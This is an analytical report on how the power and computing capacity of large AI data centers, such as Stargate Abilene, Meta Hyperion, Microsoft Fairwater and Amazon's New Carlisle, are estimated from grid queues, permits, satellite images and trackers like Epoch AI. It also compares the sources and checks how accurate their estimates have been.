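An analyst starts with the details that survive redaction, normally the utility, the area, the megawatts and the date. Land sales, tax agreements and permits then supply a list of candidate sites in that area, and company statements may supply a matching size. Galaxy (2026), the owner of the former bitcoin mine at Helios, has disclosed its Texas requests and how ERCOT provisionally classified them:

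| Project | Request | Batch Zero class |
|---|---|---|
| Helios I | 800 MW | Base load |
| Helios II | 830 MW | Base load |
| Helios III | 1,000 MW | Studied load |
| Caspian | 700 MW | Studied load |
| Selene | 900 MW | Studied load |

If a utility's plan mentioned an unnamed 830 MW customer in West Texas starting service in 2028, Helios II would be the obvious candidate, since Galaxy expects to energize it that year. A 1,000 MW customer would be much harder to place, because many developers ask for round numbers. An analyst would then follow the planned power line on a map and look for a new substation at its end. A satellite image can confirm the match once workers have cleared the ground.

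One campus can also look like several on the list. Galaxy has another 1,000 MW request at Helios, so a single location accounts for four entries and 3,630 MW in the queue. A project's official status can also differ from the company's plans. Galaxy submitted Caspian as base load, but ERCOT put it among the projects that must compete for capacity.

Generator requests can help locate planned data centers because they are public. NRG, a power company, plans a 1.2 GW gas plant in Texas to serve a new data center, and BIC Magazine's *NRG’s 1.2 GW Texas generation project advances through ERCOT’s batch zero process* (2026) reports that the project has a provisional place in Batch Zero. ERCOT's load totals don't show the data center separately, but its generator list includes counties, and an analyst may be able to find the plant there by its size.

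### The Texas audit

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT to verify data center projects before letting them advance. ERCOT stopped approving connections for data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more. In September, Abbott told the state's environment agency to halt permits for these projects. The agency resumed normal reviews on November 16, according to Kern, before ERCOT had published its findings.

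The audit collected information that outside analysts would most like to have. ERCOT sent more than 250 questions to 247 large projects and 214 medium ones, which request 25 to 75 MW and fall below the threshold for its queue. The questions cover ownership, onsite power, cooling technology, water use and tax breaks, and each company must attest that its answers are accurate. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that projects that don't respond or fail verification will lose their place in Batch Zero. By early December, 95% had responded.

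Almost none of the information in these requests and filings is public. ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page includes the questions it uses to verify Batch Zero projects, but the answers go through a private portal. For its wider survey, ERCOT first promised to publish only combined results but later asked each developer for permission to publish its answers. By December 3, six of more than 400 projects had agreed, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thought companies were worried about revealing their exact locations, so it offered to publish the county instead of GPS coordinates. With only the county, an analyst would still have to search the whole area for one building.

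ERCOT aimed to finish its reports by December 10 and present them to the commission on December 17. In January 2027, it plans to release the answers of companies that consent, but the state will not list the projects whose companies declined. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office that month, has pledged a moratorium on data centers, so the rules may change again.

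## Who publishes maps and databases, and why do their figures differ?

Grid operators and utilities keep most details of individual sites confidential, so people usually get figures for a data center from a tracker, a regularly updated public or commercial database. No tracker covers every site, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that public listings vary in completeness and accuracy.

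Trackers also count different things. Epoch AI covers AI data centers, while SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* and Cleanview also cover other data centers. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research center, introduces its atlas in *Mapping the Future of Data Centers* (2026). News Controller's *See if there's a data center near you* (2026) reposts the introduction to a map by the news outlet Business Insider.

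| Tracker | What it covers | Evidence | Who pays | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 99 AI data centers worldwide (late 2026) | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Funders of a nonprofit; clients for advisory work | The full dataset, with sources and calculations |
| SemiAnalysis | IT power at more than 5,000 data centers, 2017–2032 | Property records, permits, power data, satellite images | Cloud companies, equipment makers, investors | Some articles and videos |
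| Cleanview | Individual buildings, with both IT and total facility power | Permits, utility filings, satellite images | Customers of its platform | Its newsletter and some site pages |
| PNNL | Locations of US data centers of all kinds | Open-source location data | US Department of Energy | The map and all its data |
| Business Insider | 1,416 US data centers with air permits issued by the end of 2025 | Permits for backup generators | The news outlet | A map and searchable table |

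### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's first tracker was a list of GPU clusters, or large groups of AI chips. To build it, Epoch AI searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer", used a language model to extract the systems named in the articles, and added entries from public rankings of supercomputers. To qualify, a cluster needed, when it opened, at least 1% of the computing power of the largest cluster then known. The list grew to more than 500 entries, but it depended mainly on what owners and reporters had made public.

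The newer database, from Epoch AI, relies more on images and permits, so each entry takes more work. It launched on November 4, 2025, with 13 sites, all in the United States. By late 2026 it had 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power.

Epoch AI estimates its coverage by dividing the computing power at these sites by the world's total, which it takes from its own database of chip sales. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), that database uses financial reports and analysts' estimates for chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

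At launch, the sites in Epoch AI's database had about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, a share Epoch AI gave as about 15%. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives 5.2 million out of 20.2 million, or 26%, for March 31, 2026. *AI data centers* puts the share at 44% in mid-September, when the database had 86 sites. Epoch AI estimated 46% on December 3, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%.

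The interval is wide because both the sites' computing power and the world total are estimates. They also share some of their errors, because Epoch AI uses its sales data to infer the chips at most sites. If it overestimated sales of a new, fast chip, it would overestimate both figures, and the share could still look about right.

The share also grows slowly because the total keeps rising. Global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which cites Epoch AI's research. At that rate, it would have grown by about 29% between mid-September and December 3, so computing power at Epoch AI's sites would have had to grow by about 35% to raise the share by two points.

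Epoch AI excludes most sites that opened before 2024 and generally adds the largest sites first. It accepts smaller ones abroad to make the database more balanced internationally, so the number of sites in each country is a poor guide to that country's share of computing. It includes a planned site only if construction has begun and completion seems reasonably likely, so a Texas project that had only filed a connection request would not qualify.

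This rule limits most of the database's projections to the next two or three years. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart made from Epoch AI's data, cautions that its flat line after 2029 marks the end of the dataset and is not a forecast.

Epoch AI labels each chip owner and user it names as confident, likely or speculative. When it listed 96 sites, it named an owner for 90% of them and a user for 74%. Its *AI data centers updates* records later changes, which can be large. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Its estimate of the site's IT power fell only from 199 to 197 MW, so most of the cut came from a new assumption about the chips inside.

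### Commercial databases and public maps

SemiAnalysis sells its model as an Excel workbook with quarterly updates, separately from its newsletter. The model assigns power to individual tenants and divides OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity in each building between training and serving, a split that outsiders cannot check.

Cleanview's records for individual buildings are useful where a campus has grown in stages. Meta opened five buildings at New Albany, Ohio, between 2020 and 2023, then added AI buildings of a new design and, more recently, tents powered by gas turbines. A single figure for the campus would combine ordinary cloud capacity with AI capacity.

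Cleanview also compares images from different months to check companies' claims. In April 2026 the developer Fermi America said on its website that it had finished the first stage of construction at Project Matador. Cleanview's images showed that none of the data center buildings had started going up and that the site was not changing from month to month.

PNNL's atlas shows data centers alongside fiber-optic cables, power infrastructure and water supplies. It also projects where large new data centers are likely to appear, based on developers' usual site preferences. These projected locations come from a model, not from project announcements.

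Directories such as Data Center Map, which dates from 2007, and Baxtel gather listings from permits, news and other public sources. They help readers find data centers in a particular city, but a listing doesn't show that a building contains AI chips. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), a newsletter article, also recommends datacenterHawk and dcByte, two research firms that follow the data center market.

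Business Insider's reporters requested permit applications for backup generators, according to Site Selection (2025). Their map gives a low and a high estimate of each site's electricity use. It includes permitted sites that have not been built yet, and it doesn't separate AI data centers from others. *Are AI data centers coming to your area?* describes another free map, trackdatacenters.com, where volunteers record proposed data centers in 18 states.

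Industry totals differ even more because they count different kinds of sites at different stages:

- **Operating:** S&P Global (2026) puts the grid power supplied to American hyperscale, leased and crypto-mining data centers at 64.4 GW in 2025, about three times the total facility power of Epoch AI's 99 sites worldwide.
- **Under construction:** Arnold (2026), an analyst at BloombergNEF, counted more than 23 GW of capacity worldwide at the end of September 2025.
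- **Proposed:** Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals of more than 100 MW each in the first half of 2026.

Some of the announced capacity may open late or never. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (February 2026) reported the research firm Sightline Climate's estimate that up to 11 GW of capacity due that year showed no signs of construction. A tracker of announcements would include those projects, but Epoch AI's rules would exclude them.

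### Amazon's New Carlisle campus

In early 2026, SemiAnalysis ranked Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, fourth among the largest AI data centers. Epoch AI expected the same campus, where Anthropic uses Amazon's chips, to be the first to reach 1 GW. Epoch AI's claim is a forecast, so it is compatible with the ranking. Data Center Richness describes the 1 GW as IT power, but Epoch AI's forecast at launch was for total facility power.

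Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech*, an undated list that draws partly on SemiAnalysis, also ranks New Carlisle fourth, with 420 to 500 MW in operation. The top three are a Meta site with over 500 MW and two Google clusters with over 500 MW each for AI.

The figures differ partly because trackers draw site boundaries differently. SemiAnalysis combines campuses linked by fast networks. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* describes Google's Ohio cluster as four campuses in three counties. Epoch AI usually counts buildings as one data center only if they are within about 10 km of each other, so it lists New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster separately. It also lists Omaha and Papillion, Nebraska, and Council Bluffs, Iowa, separately.

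Combining Epoch AI's entries for the three Ohio sites, or for the three in Nebraska and Iowa, would not have put either group above New Carlisle in its ranking. In the table that Epoch AI published in June 2026, the Ohio sites had a total of about 440,000 H100-equivalents early that year, the Nebraska and Iowa sites had about 240,000, and New Carlisle had 471,000.

Ranking by megawatts favours Google more than ranking by computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's two oldest buildings at Omaha have 510 to 610 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 750 at New Carlisle. Neowin reports that each Google cluster has more than 1 GW in total, but that includes ordinary cloud computing, so the ranking also depends on whether a list counts that capacity.

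The other main question is how many buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the first seven at 398 MW of IT power, or about 480 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2, which falls within Neowin's range. In October 2025, the head of Amazon Web Services said about 500,000 chips were running there, which Epoch AI judged to be consistent with seven buildings.

By December 23, Epoch AI had added four more buildings at New Carlisle, which raised its estimate to 626 MW. Nobody had announced that they had opened, but Epoch AI inferred it because their roofs had been complete for more than seven months and their generators looked finished. With only seven buildings, New Carlisle would rank behind the three sites above 500 MW, but with eleven it could rank first. Epoch AI can't use outdoor cooling to check whether the four buildings are running, because the campus uses Amazon's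 standard design, which has no visible fans.

Later figures vary for similar reasons. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that the campus became "fully operational" in October 2025, but also that only seven of the 30 planned buildings had opened in the first seven months.

| Figure | Source and date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 398 MW | Epoch AI, June 2025 | IT power of 7 buildings |
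| 420–500 MW | Neowin, undated | Power in operation, type not stated |
| 626 MW | Epoch AI, December 2025 | IT power of 11 buildings |
| 910 MW | Epoch AI, March 2026 | IT power of 16 buildings |
| 1.1 GW | Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Epoch AI, May 2026 | Probably total facility power of the same 16 buildings |
| 1,037 MW | Epoch AI, October 2026 | IT power of 18 buildings |
| 1,925 MW | Epoch AI, projection for March 2028 | IT power of 32 buildings |
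| 2.2 GW | DataCenterNews, November 2025 | Planned power of 30 buildings |
| 2.3 GW | Air permit, May 2026 | Planned total facility power |

At a peak PUE of 1.2, 910 MW of IT power corresponds to about 1.1 GW of total power, and 1,925 MW to 2.3 GW, so the figures in each pair agree.

Epoch AI raised its figure to 1,037 MW without a new image. Its latest picture, from June 3, 2026, showed two roofed buildings with generators and cooling still under construction. Epoch AI assumes a building opens about five months after its roof is complete, but it allowed four extra months for the unfinished equipment and counted both buildings as open from October 19.

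This moved New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI then listed at 946 MW. Epoch AI later raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, and New Carlisle fell to second. It ranked third by computing power, behind Stargate Abilene, because Abilene has more H100-equivalents per megawatt.

### Which trackers are independent of each other

Several trackers repeat Epoch AI's figures, which anyone may reuse with credit. Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* names Epoch AI's data as the starting point for its tracker, computecompute.org. Built for AI's *The AI data center buildout, tracked from the source* lists New Carlisle, with "High" confidence, at 910 MW and $34.5 billion, the same as Epoch AI's figures from March 2026. This match is not evidence that the figures are right.

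Copying can also spread mistakes. Epoch AI's June 2026 table contained an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities" with the same dates and computing power as Google's Omaha site. Anyone who added up the whole table would have counted Omaha twice.

The Federation's study isn't independent of Epoch AI either. Its author worked on Epoch AI's database as a fellow and built on information that other project members had collected.

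Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis and Cleanview each do their own research, but they read many of the same kinds of public records, so an outdated permit could mislead all three. Epoch AI also finds some sites through other databases and takes part of its default PUE from SemiAnalysis. Business Insider obtained its permits directly and estimates electricity use itself, so its figures are a useful check on Epoch AI's, except where both relied on the same permit.

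## How were Stargate Abilene, Meta Hyperion and Microsoft Fairwater reconstructed from public records?

Trackers often repeat one another's figures, so judging an estimate requires checking the records behind it. Stargate Abilene has an unusually extensive public record of permits, contractors' accounts, company statements and satellite images. Much of the early evidence about Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana concerned power plants. The plans for Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin changed after analysts published their projections.

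The latest estimates come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* and the Fairwater entry from Epoch AI:

| Campus | IT power in operation | Projected IT power | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 824 MW | November 1, 2026 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 0 MW | 1,632 MW (early 2028) | September 21, 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 369 MW | 2,263 MW (spring 2028) | July 25, 2026 |

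### Abilene: one site under several names

The energy company Lancium is developing the Abilene campus. Crusoe builds the data centers there, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development*, the electrical contractor's own account, gives the dates for the substations. The early plans come from announcements by Crusoe (2024, 2025) and its law firm, Norton Rose Fulbright (2024). Epoch AI supplies the construction and opening dates.

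| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Work begins on a 200 MW substation | Contractor |
| May 31, 2024 | Workers clear land for Buildings 1 and 2 | Satellite images |
| July 18, 2024 | Crusoe announces a 200 MW data center and plans for 1.2 GW | Company statement |
| August 2024 | Texas issues the first air authorization; an architect dates the site plan for Building 2 | Permit file |
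| October 2024 | Crusoe's lawyers describe the first phase as two 100 MW data centers | Press release |
| January 2025 | Crusoe's consultants apply for ten gas turbines | Permit file |
| March 18, 2025 | Crusoe announces eight buildings with up to 50,000 chips each | Company statement |
| September 26, 2025 | Building 1 is running | Satellite image, company statement |
| December 24, 2025 | Building 2 is running | State building record, satellite image |
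| March 10, 2026 | A second substation, of 1 GW, is fully live | Contractor |
| May 23, 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 are running | Estimate based on images and an Oracle post |
| September 10, 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 are running | Oracle earnings call |
| November 1, 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 are running | Extrapolation from images |

Someone who searched Texas records for OpenAI or Stargate could easily have missed the Abilene site, because it appears as Longhorn Data Center in the air permits and as Ludicrous in the architect's drawings in the same file. In *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025), an environmental consultant for the site told the state that Abilene DC 1 had transferred the permit to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association. Both organisations gave contact addresses at Crusoe.

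Data Center Dynamics reports that the turbine application has the same address as Project Ludicrous, which observers already believed to be the first Stargate site. Public notices from TCEQ also give the coordinates to five decimal places, so an analyst can use them to find the location in a satellite image.

The plan for Building 2 shows a one-storey data center of about 484,960 square feet (45,000 square metres). Two buildings of that size would have 970,000 square feet and eight would have 3.9 million, close to the 980,000 Crusoe announced for the first two and the approximately 4 million it announced for the campus.

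### Six estimates for one building

Crusoe's power figures are harder to reconcile. Its first phase has 200 MW in two buildings, or 100 MW each, but the whole campus has 1.2 GW in eight, or 150 MW each. The first figure is probably IT power and the second total facility power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that developers of the Stargate sites have been inconsistent about which they report.

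Epoch AI has six figures for total facility power at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building. Some are direct reports, and others come from its cooling and chip models. Epoch AI compared them and chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent, rather than taking an average, which one high value would have raised.

A similar comparison is possible with the public figures for the site:

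| Evidence | Calculation | Total facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Campus total from Crusoe | 1,200 MW ÷ 8 | 150 MW |
| IT power from Crusoe | 103 MW × peak PUE of 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Chip count from Crusoe | 50,000 B200s × 2.09 kW × 1.4 | 146 MW |
| Two substations | (1,000 + 200 MW) ÷ 8 | 150 MW |
| Turbines for Building 1 | 5 × 34.1 MW | 171 MW |
| Turbines for Building 2 | 360.5 − 170.5 MW | 190 MW |

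The two turbine figures are upper limits. A drawing in the permit file connects Building 1 to GE turbines and Building 2 to turbines from Solar, a Caterpillar subsidiary. The state's notice rates the five GE turbines at 34.1 MW each, which leaves 190 MW for the five Solar turbines. If one turbine in each group is a spare, the GE group can deliver 136 MW and the Solar group 152 MW, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW. The drawing has places for six turbines of each type, but the application was for ten in total, so limits based on the drawing alone would be too high.

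The first three rows agree closely, but they all depend on information from Crusoe. Their agreement would prove little if the company calculated its chip count from the power it planned to supply. The substations and turbines are better checks because other companies built them and they are visible from above. The cooling equipment is also a better check. A close-up of the site shows rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI identified as air-cooled chillers. Its cooling model can convert the fans into megawatts without any figure from Crusoe.

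Crusoe wrote that each building could operate up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s". Given the power figures, this can only mean 50,000 individual chips. If it meant 50,000 two-chip modules, a building would need about 209 MW of IT power, twice the figure Crusoe's lawyers gave.

The choice of peak PUE matters almost as much. *Powering progress* (Chan, 2025), a summary of Crusoe's 2024 impact report, gives a target PUE of 1.2 to 1.3. With 103 MW of IT power, that would mean 124 to 134 MW per building, below all six of Epoch AI's values. The target is probably a yearly average, not a peak. Epoch AI's 147 MW implies a peak PUE of 1.43. It uses the same ratio to estimate 2 GW of total power from 1.4 GW of IT power at another Stargate site, in nearby Shackelford County, so an error in the ratio would probably affect both estimates.

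Eight buildings at 147 MW each come to 1,176 MW, which Epoch AI rounds to 1.2 GW. The ends of its per-building range would give totals of 1,112 MW and 1,520 MW. The higher total is more than the two substations were designed to supply, so at that load the site would still need its turbines after the grid connection was complete.

### Which Abilene buildings are running?

On September 30, 2025, Crusoe announced that the first phase was live, so Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* lists 200 MW as energized that month. Epoch AI counted only Building 1, at 103 MW, because a September 26 image showed parked cars beside it but trucks and construction equipment beside Building 2. Epoch AI dated Building 2's opening to December 24, the expected completion date in a state filing for fitting out four data halls. By January 15, Building 2 looked as complete as Building 1.

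Epoch AI made the opposite mistake on April 17, 2026, when it reported that four buildings were operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational in Abilene, which corresponds to two buildings. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate back to Buildings 1 and 2 the same day and moved the start of the next two to late May. In images from March 24, Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two, a clue that they were not yet operating.

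Oracle later confirmed the size of the buildings. On its September 10, 2026 earnings call, an executive said the company had delivered six of the eight to the customer, representing 618 MW and 75% of the total. That is exactly 103 MW per building. This is the strongest evidence for the site, since Oracle owns the chips and its investors rely on what it tells them. Epoch AI still has to assume that "delivered" means the chips are installed and ready to use.

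The evidence is weakest for Buildings 7 and 8, for which Oracle gave no date. Epoch AI noticed that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had in September 2025, and assumed it would also take seven months to open from that stage, as it then thought Building 3 had. Epoch AI calls this reasoning naive, and its timeline now puts Building 3's opening in May instead of April. The 206 MW of IT power attributed to Buildings 7 and 8 is therefore an extrapolation, and the other 618 MW of the 824 MW estimate for Abilene is confirmed.

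Even a confirmed building may not run continuously. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites reporting by The Information that the site went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. An image taken then would still have shown finished buildings.

### Abilene's turbines and the cancelled expansion

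Sources disagree about what the gas turbines at Stargate Abilene are for. The permit application describes them as "primary and backup power". According to The Texas Tribune, the permit allows continuous use, but Crusoe said it would use them only for backup. ENR, a construction magazine, reports that the builders added a gas plant because the existing 200 MW substation could not supply the project. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the site as running on a mix of onsite gas and grid power.

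Most likely, the turbines helped to supply the first buildings and will become backup as the grid connection grows. Two buildings at 147 MW each need 294 MW, more than the older substation's original rating. Epoch AI nevertheless judged that this substation could power both, so it must be assuming that a 2024 expansion, which added a third bay, raised the substation's capacity to about 300 MW. Mortenson's account does not give the capacity after the expansion.

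The newer substation posed the same risk of double counting as the change of cooling equipment at Colossus 1. To save time, Mortenson installed three temporary transformers among the five main ones and expected to replace them by October 2026, so old and new units could be on the site at the same time.

OpenAI planned to enlarge the campus to 2.1 GW but cancelled the expansion in March 2026, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* treats Microsoft's site as a separate data center and, as of July 25, 2026, projects 672 MW of IT power there in two buildings by late 2027. Workers began clearing the land in November 2025, when the buildings were still meant for OpenAI, and the change of tenant would not have been visible on the ground.

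State records do not make this distinction. In a second TCEQ notice, Crusoe's application for more turbines uses the name Longhorn and the same coordinates as the original plant. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists 360.5 MW of turbines in operation and another 1,398 MW planned for 2027. Dividing the combined capacity among OpenAI's eight buildings would give 220 MW each, about 50% more than Epoch AI's estimate.

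The planned turbines are probably for Microsoft's buildings, which are due to open in the same year. Cleanview instead links them to the original campus. Crusoe has ordered 29 GE turbines totaling nearly 1 GW, which with 180 MW from Solar would match the 1.2 GW planned for that campus. But Crusoe has not said where all the turbines will go, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Hyperion: power plants before data centers

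In December 2024, Meta announced a $10 billion data center on 2,250 acres (9 square kilometres) in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The land had belonged to the state (Anderson, 2025, *In Rural Louisiana, Meta’s New Data Center Promises Growth*). Land clearing began on December 20.

The local utility, Entergy, applied to build three gas plants and new transmission lines for Hyperion, and regulators approved the plants in 2025. Analysts therefore had an official figure in megawatts when the site was little more than foundations. In an image from October 19, 2025, the foundations matched the layout in architectural drawings published that year. By April 19, 2026, Buildings 1 and 2 had roofs and most of their cooling equipment, and work on the roofs and cooling of Buildings 3 and 6 was under way.

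Fortune (2026) reports that Meta quietly bought another 1,400 acres for Hyperion and, on March 27, 2026, agreed with Entergy to finance seven more gas plants, bringing the total to ten. The ten plants would total 7.5 GW and increase Louisiana's generating capacity by more than 30%. On July 13, Meta announced that Hyperion would provide more than 5 GW of computing power, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (2026).

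Because these figures describe different stages, they belong in separate rows:

| Stage | What it covers | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced by Meta | The complete campus | Over 5 GW of computing power |
| Agreed with the utility | Seven more gas plants | About 5.2 GW of generation |
| Approved | Three gas plants | 2,262 MW of generation |
| Under construction | First phase of the data center | 1,632 MW of IT power (estimate) |
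| Operating | None | 0 MW |

The plants' generating capacity should not be added to the data center's demand, because the plants exist to meet that demand. MISO, the grid operator, planned substations for a 1.8 GW load at the site. Adding the capacity of the three approved plants to that load would give about 4 GW, roughly twice the size of the first phase.

Epoch AI's estimate of 1,632 MW of IT power corresponds to about 1,960 MW of total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. That lies between MISO's 1.8 GW and the 2,064 MW given for the campus in an S&P Global credit rating report. At the same PUE, MISO's figure would support only 1,500 MW of IT power, so Epoch AI's estimate would be about 9% too high if the grid supplied all the electricity. Epoch AI assumes that the three gas plants provide backup power.

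The strongest evidence for Hyperion is the approved gas plants and the images of roofs and cooling equipment, which independently point to a first phase of around 2 GW of total power. The evidence for 5 GW of IT power is much weaker. That would require about 6 GW in total, which ten gas plants could supply with 1.5 GW in reserve, but seven of those plants have only an agreement to build them, not an approval. In September, Epoch AI still saw no concrete evidence that Meta would build the full 5 GW at Hyperion alone.

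Budgets can also help show what an announcement covers. Epoch AI's cost model estimates $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility work. Meta's latest budget is more than $50 billion for more than 5 GW, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the model's cost for a site without chips. With chips, the model gives $190 billion for 5 GW, near the $200 billion estimate reported by The Next Web. Meta's budget and the $200 billion estimate may therefore describe the same project, with only the larger figure including chips.

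In its timeline for Hyperion, Epoch AI projects that new power stations will be in service on December 1, 2026. The entry is easy to misread because it is written in the present tense, but Epoch AI last updated the page on September 21. Epoch AI also projects that the first phase will open on January 1, 2028, based on a Meta blog post. No company statement has yet confirmed that any building is running.

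Hyperion's computing capacity is even less certain. Epoch AI projects 4.1 million H100-equivalents for the first phase, or about 2,500 per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene. About half of the projection therefore depends on the assumption that Meta will install chips about twice as efficient as Abilene's.

### Fairwater: a plan that changed

Microsoft began clearing land for its first building in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in July 2023. In January 2025, construction paused on a second area to the northwest. Two months later, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the first phase was "fully on track". The pause and the spokesperson's statement are compatible because they concern different parts of the campus, but someone who knew about only one of them would have misjudged the project.

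heise online's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"* reports that when Microsoft presented the Fairwater site in September 2025, it gave a cost of $3.3 billion and promised hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips in early 2026. Epoch AI puts the cost of Building 1 at $14 billion including chips. Without chips, at $12 billion per gigawatt, the building's 369 MW of IT power would cost about $4.4 billion, so Microsoft's figure probably excludes them. The same power would run about 177,000 B200s, a little short of "hundreds of thousands", which would fit two buildings better than one.

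Epoch AI's September image showed Building 1 with its cooling and generators apparently complete, the foundation of Building 2, and early work on a third. In January 2026 the first building looked finished, but Microsoft's announcements implied that it was not yet fully operational. Microsoft later announced on X that Fairwater had become operational on April 16. This announcement is the strongest evidence for the site, but it confirms the opening date and not the power capacity.

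The projections for the full campus changed more than the estimate for the first building. The earlier figures below come from Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) and from Epoch AI's launch announcement the same month:

| | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 4 | 11 |
| Total facility power | 3.3 GW | About 2.7 GW |
| Computing capacity | 5 million H100-equivalents | 4.5 million H100-equivalents |
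| Cost | Over $100 billion | $85.7 billion |
| Full operation | September 2027 | May 2028 |

The 2.7 GW figure is Epoch AI's 2,263 MW of IT power multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.2. In November 2025, Epoch AI assumed that each building would use around a gigawatt and warned that its estimates for the site were more speculative than others. It now puts Building 1 at about 440 MW in total.

The number of buildings changed because Microsoft redesigned the second area. An image from May 2026 showed that workers had regraded the land, replacing the original layout with one for nine buildings. The levelled earth shows where buildings might go but not how much power they will use. Epoch AI estimates that the nine will have 1,526 MW of IT power, or about 170 MW each, less than half of Building 1's. It also assumes that all of them will take two years to build.

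These nine buildings are the weakest part of the estimate, and they account for two thirds of the projected power. MISO planned for 1,480 MW of new load for Microsoft in Mount Pleasant in 2026, which matches neither the roughly 880 MW that Buildings 1 and 2 would need nor the roughly 2.7 GW for all eleven. Microsoft may have reserved capacity for part of the second area, or the load may include other buildings. Epoch AI acknowledges that MISO's figure is not fully consistent with its own estimate.

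### Two data centers called Fairwater

Microsoft also uses the name Fairwater for a campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, near Atlanta. Energy Central's *Microsoft CEO announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports that the company planned identical Fairwater clusters at other sites from the start. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes related campuses in the United Kingdom and Norway, so Microsoft may use the name for more sites.

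Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists 636 MW of IT power in four buildings at the Georgia campus as of July 17, 2026, compared with 369 MW in Wisconsin. Georgia's first two buildings were running by October 14, 2025, six months before Wisconsin's, so a report that Fairwater opened in 2025 would be true only of the Georgia campus. Using Georgia's figure for the Wisconsin site would overstate Wisconsin's IT power by 72%.

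Epoch AI also changed its name for the Georgia campus. Its November 2025 announcement listed the campus as "Microsoft Fayetteville" and used "Fairwater" for Wisconsin, so someone combining that list with a later one could count the Georgia campus twice. Epoch AI treats the two campuses as separate data centers but gives both the project label "Microsoft AI WAN". A total by project would be about 1,005 MW of IT power in July 2026, but no single Fairwater site had that much.

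In Georgia, the data center company QTS built the campus and Microsoft rents it, so a search of property records for Microsoft might not find the site. In May 2026, two more buildings were under construction there, and Epoch AI did not know whether Microsoft would rent them. Adding them to the Fairwater total would require evidence of who will rent them, which the images cannot provide.

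## How close have the estimates come to figures disclosed later?

Analysts can check an estimate when the company behind a site later publishes its own figure. This is a fair test only if the analysts published first, because otherwise they may have adjusted their estimate to match. The Federation of American Scientists' estimate for the Memphis substation does not meet this condition.

The estimate and the disclosed figure must also measure the same kind of power and cover the same buildings on the same date. According to Epoch AI, IT power at xAI's Colossus 2 nearly quadrupled between October 2025 and June 2026, so a difference of a few months between the two dates can matter more than an error in the method.

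### Epoch AI's own error figures

Epoch AI learned the actual cooling capacity in two cases, and it calls its cooling model's estimates for them near-perfect. Google's Omaha site appears to be one of the two, though the estimate matches only if it covers the towers of both buildings. In other cases, Epoch AI compared the model with a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value.

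These results probably make the model look more accurate than it is. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. A model tuned on a group of sites will usually fit them better than new ones. A stricter test would leave out one site at a time, fit the model to the rest and predict the missing one. Some of the reference values are also estimates, because converting a chip count into IT power requires an assumed power per chip.

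A match on cooling capacity also tests only one step of the calculation. Even if the model's estimate of 240 MW of cooling is correct, the site's IT power could be 218 MW or 185 MW, depending on whether the cooling overhead is 1.1 or 1.3, and the type of chip is still unknown.

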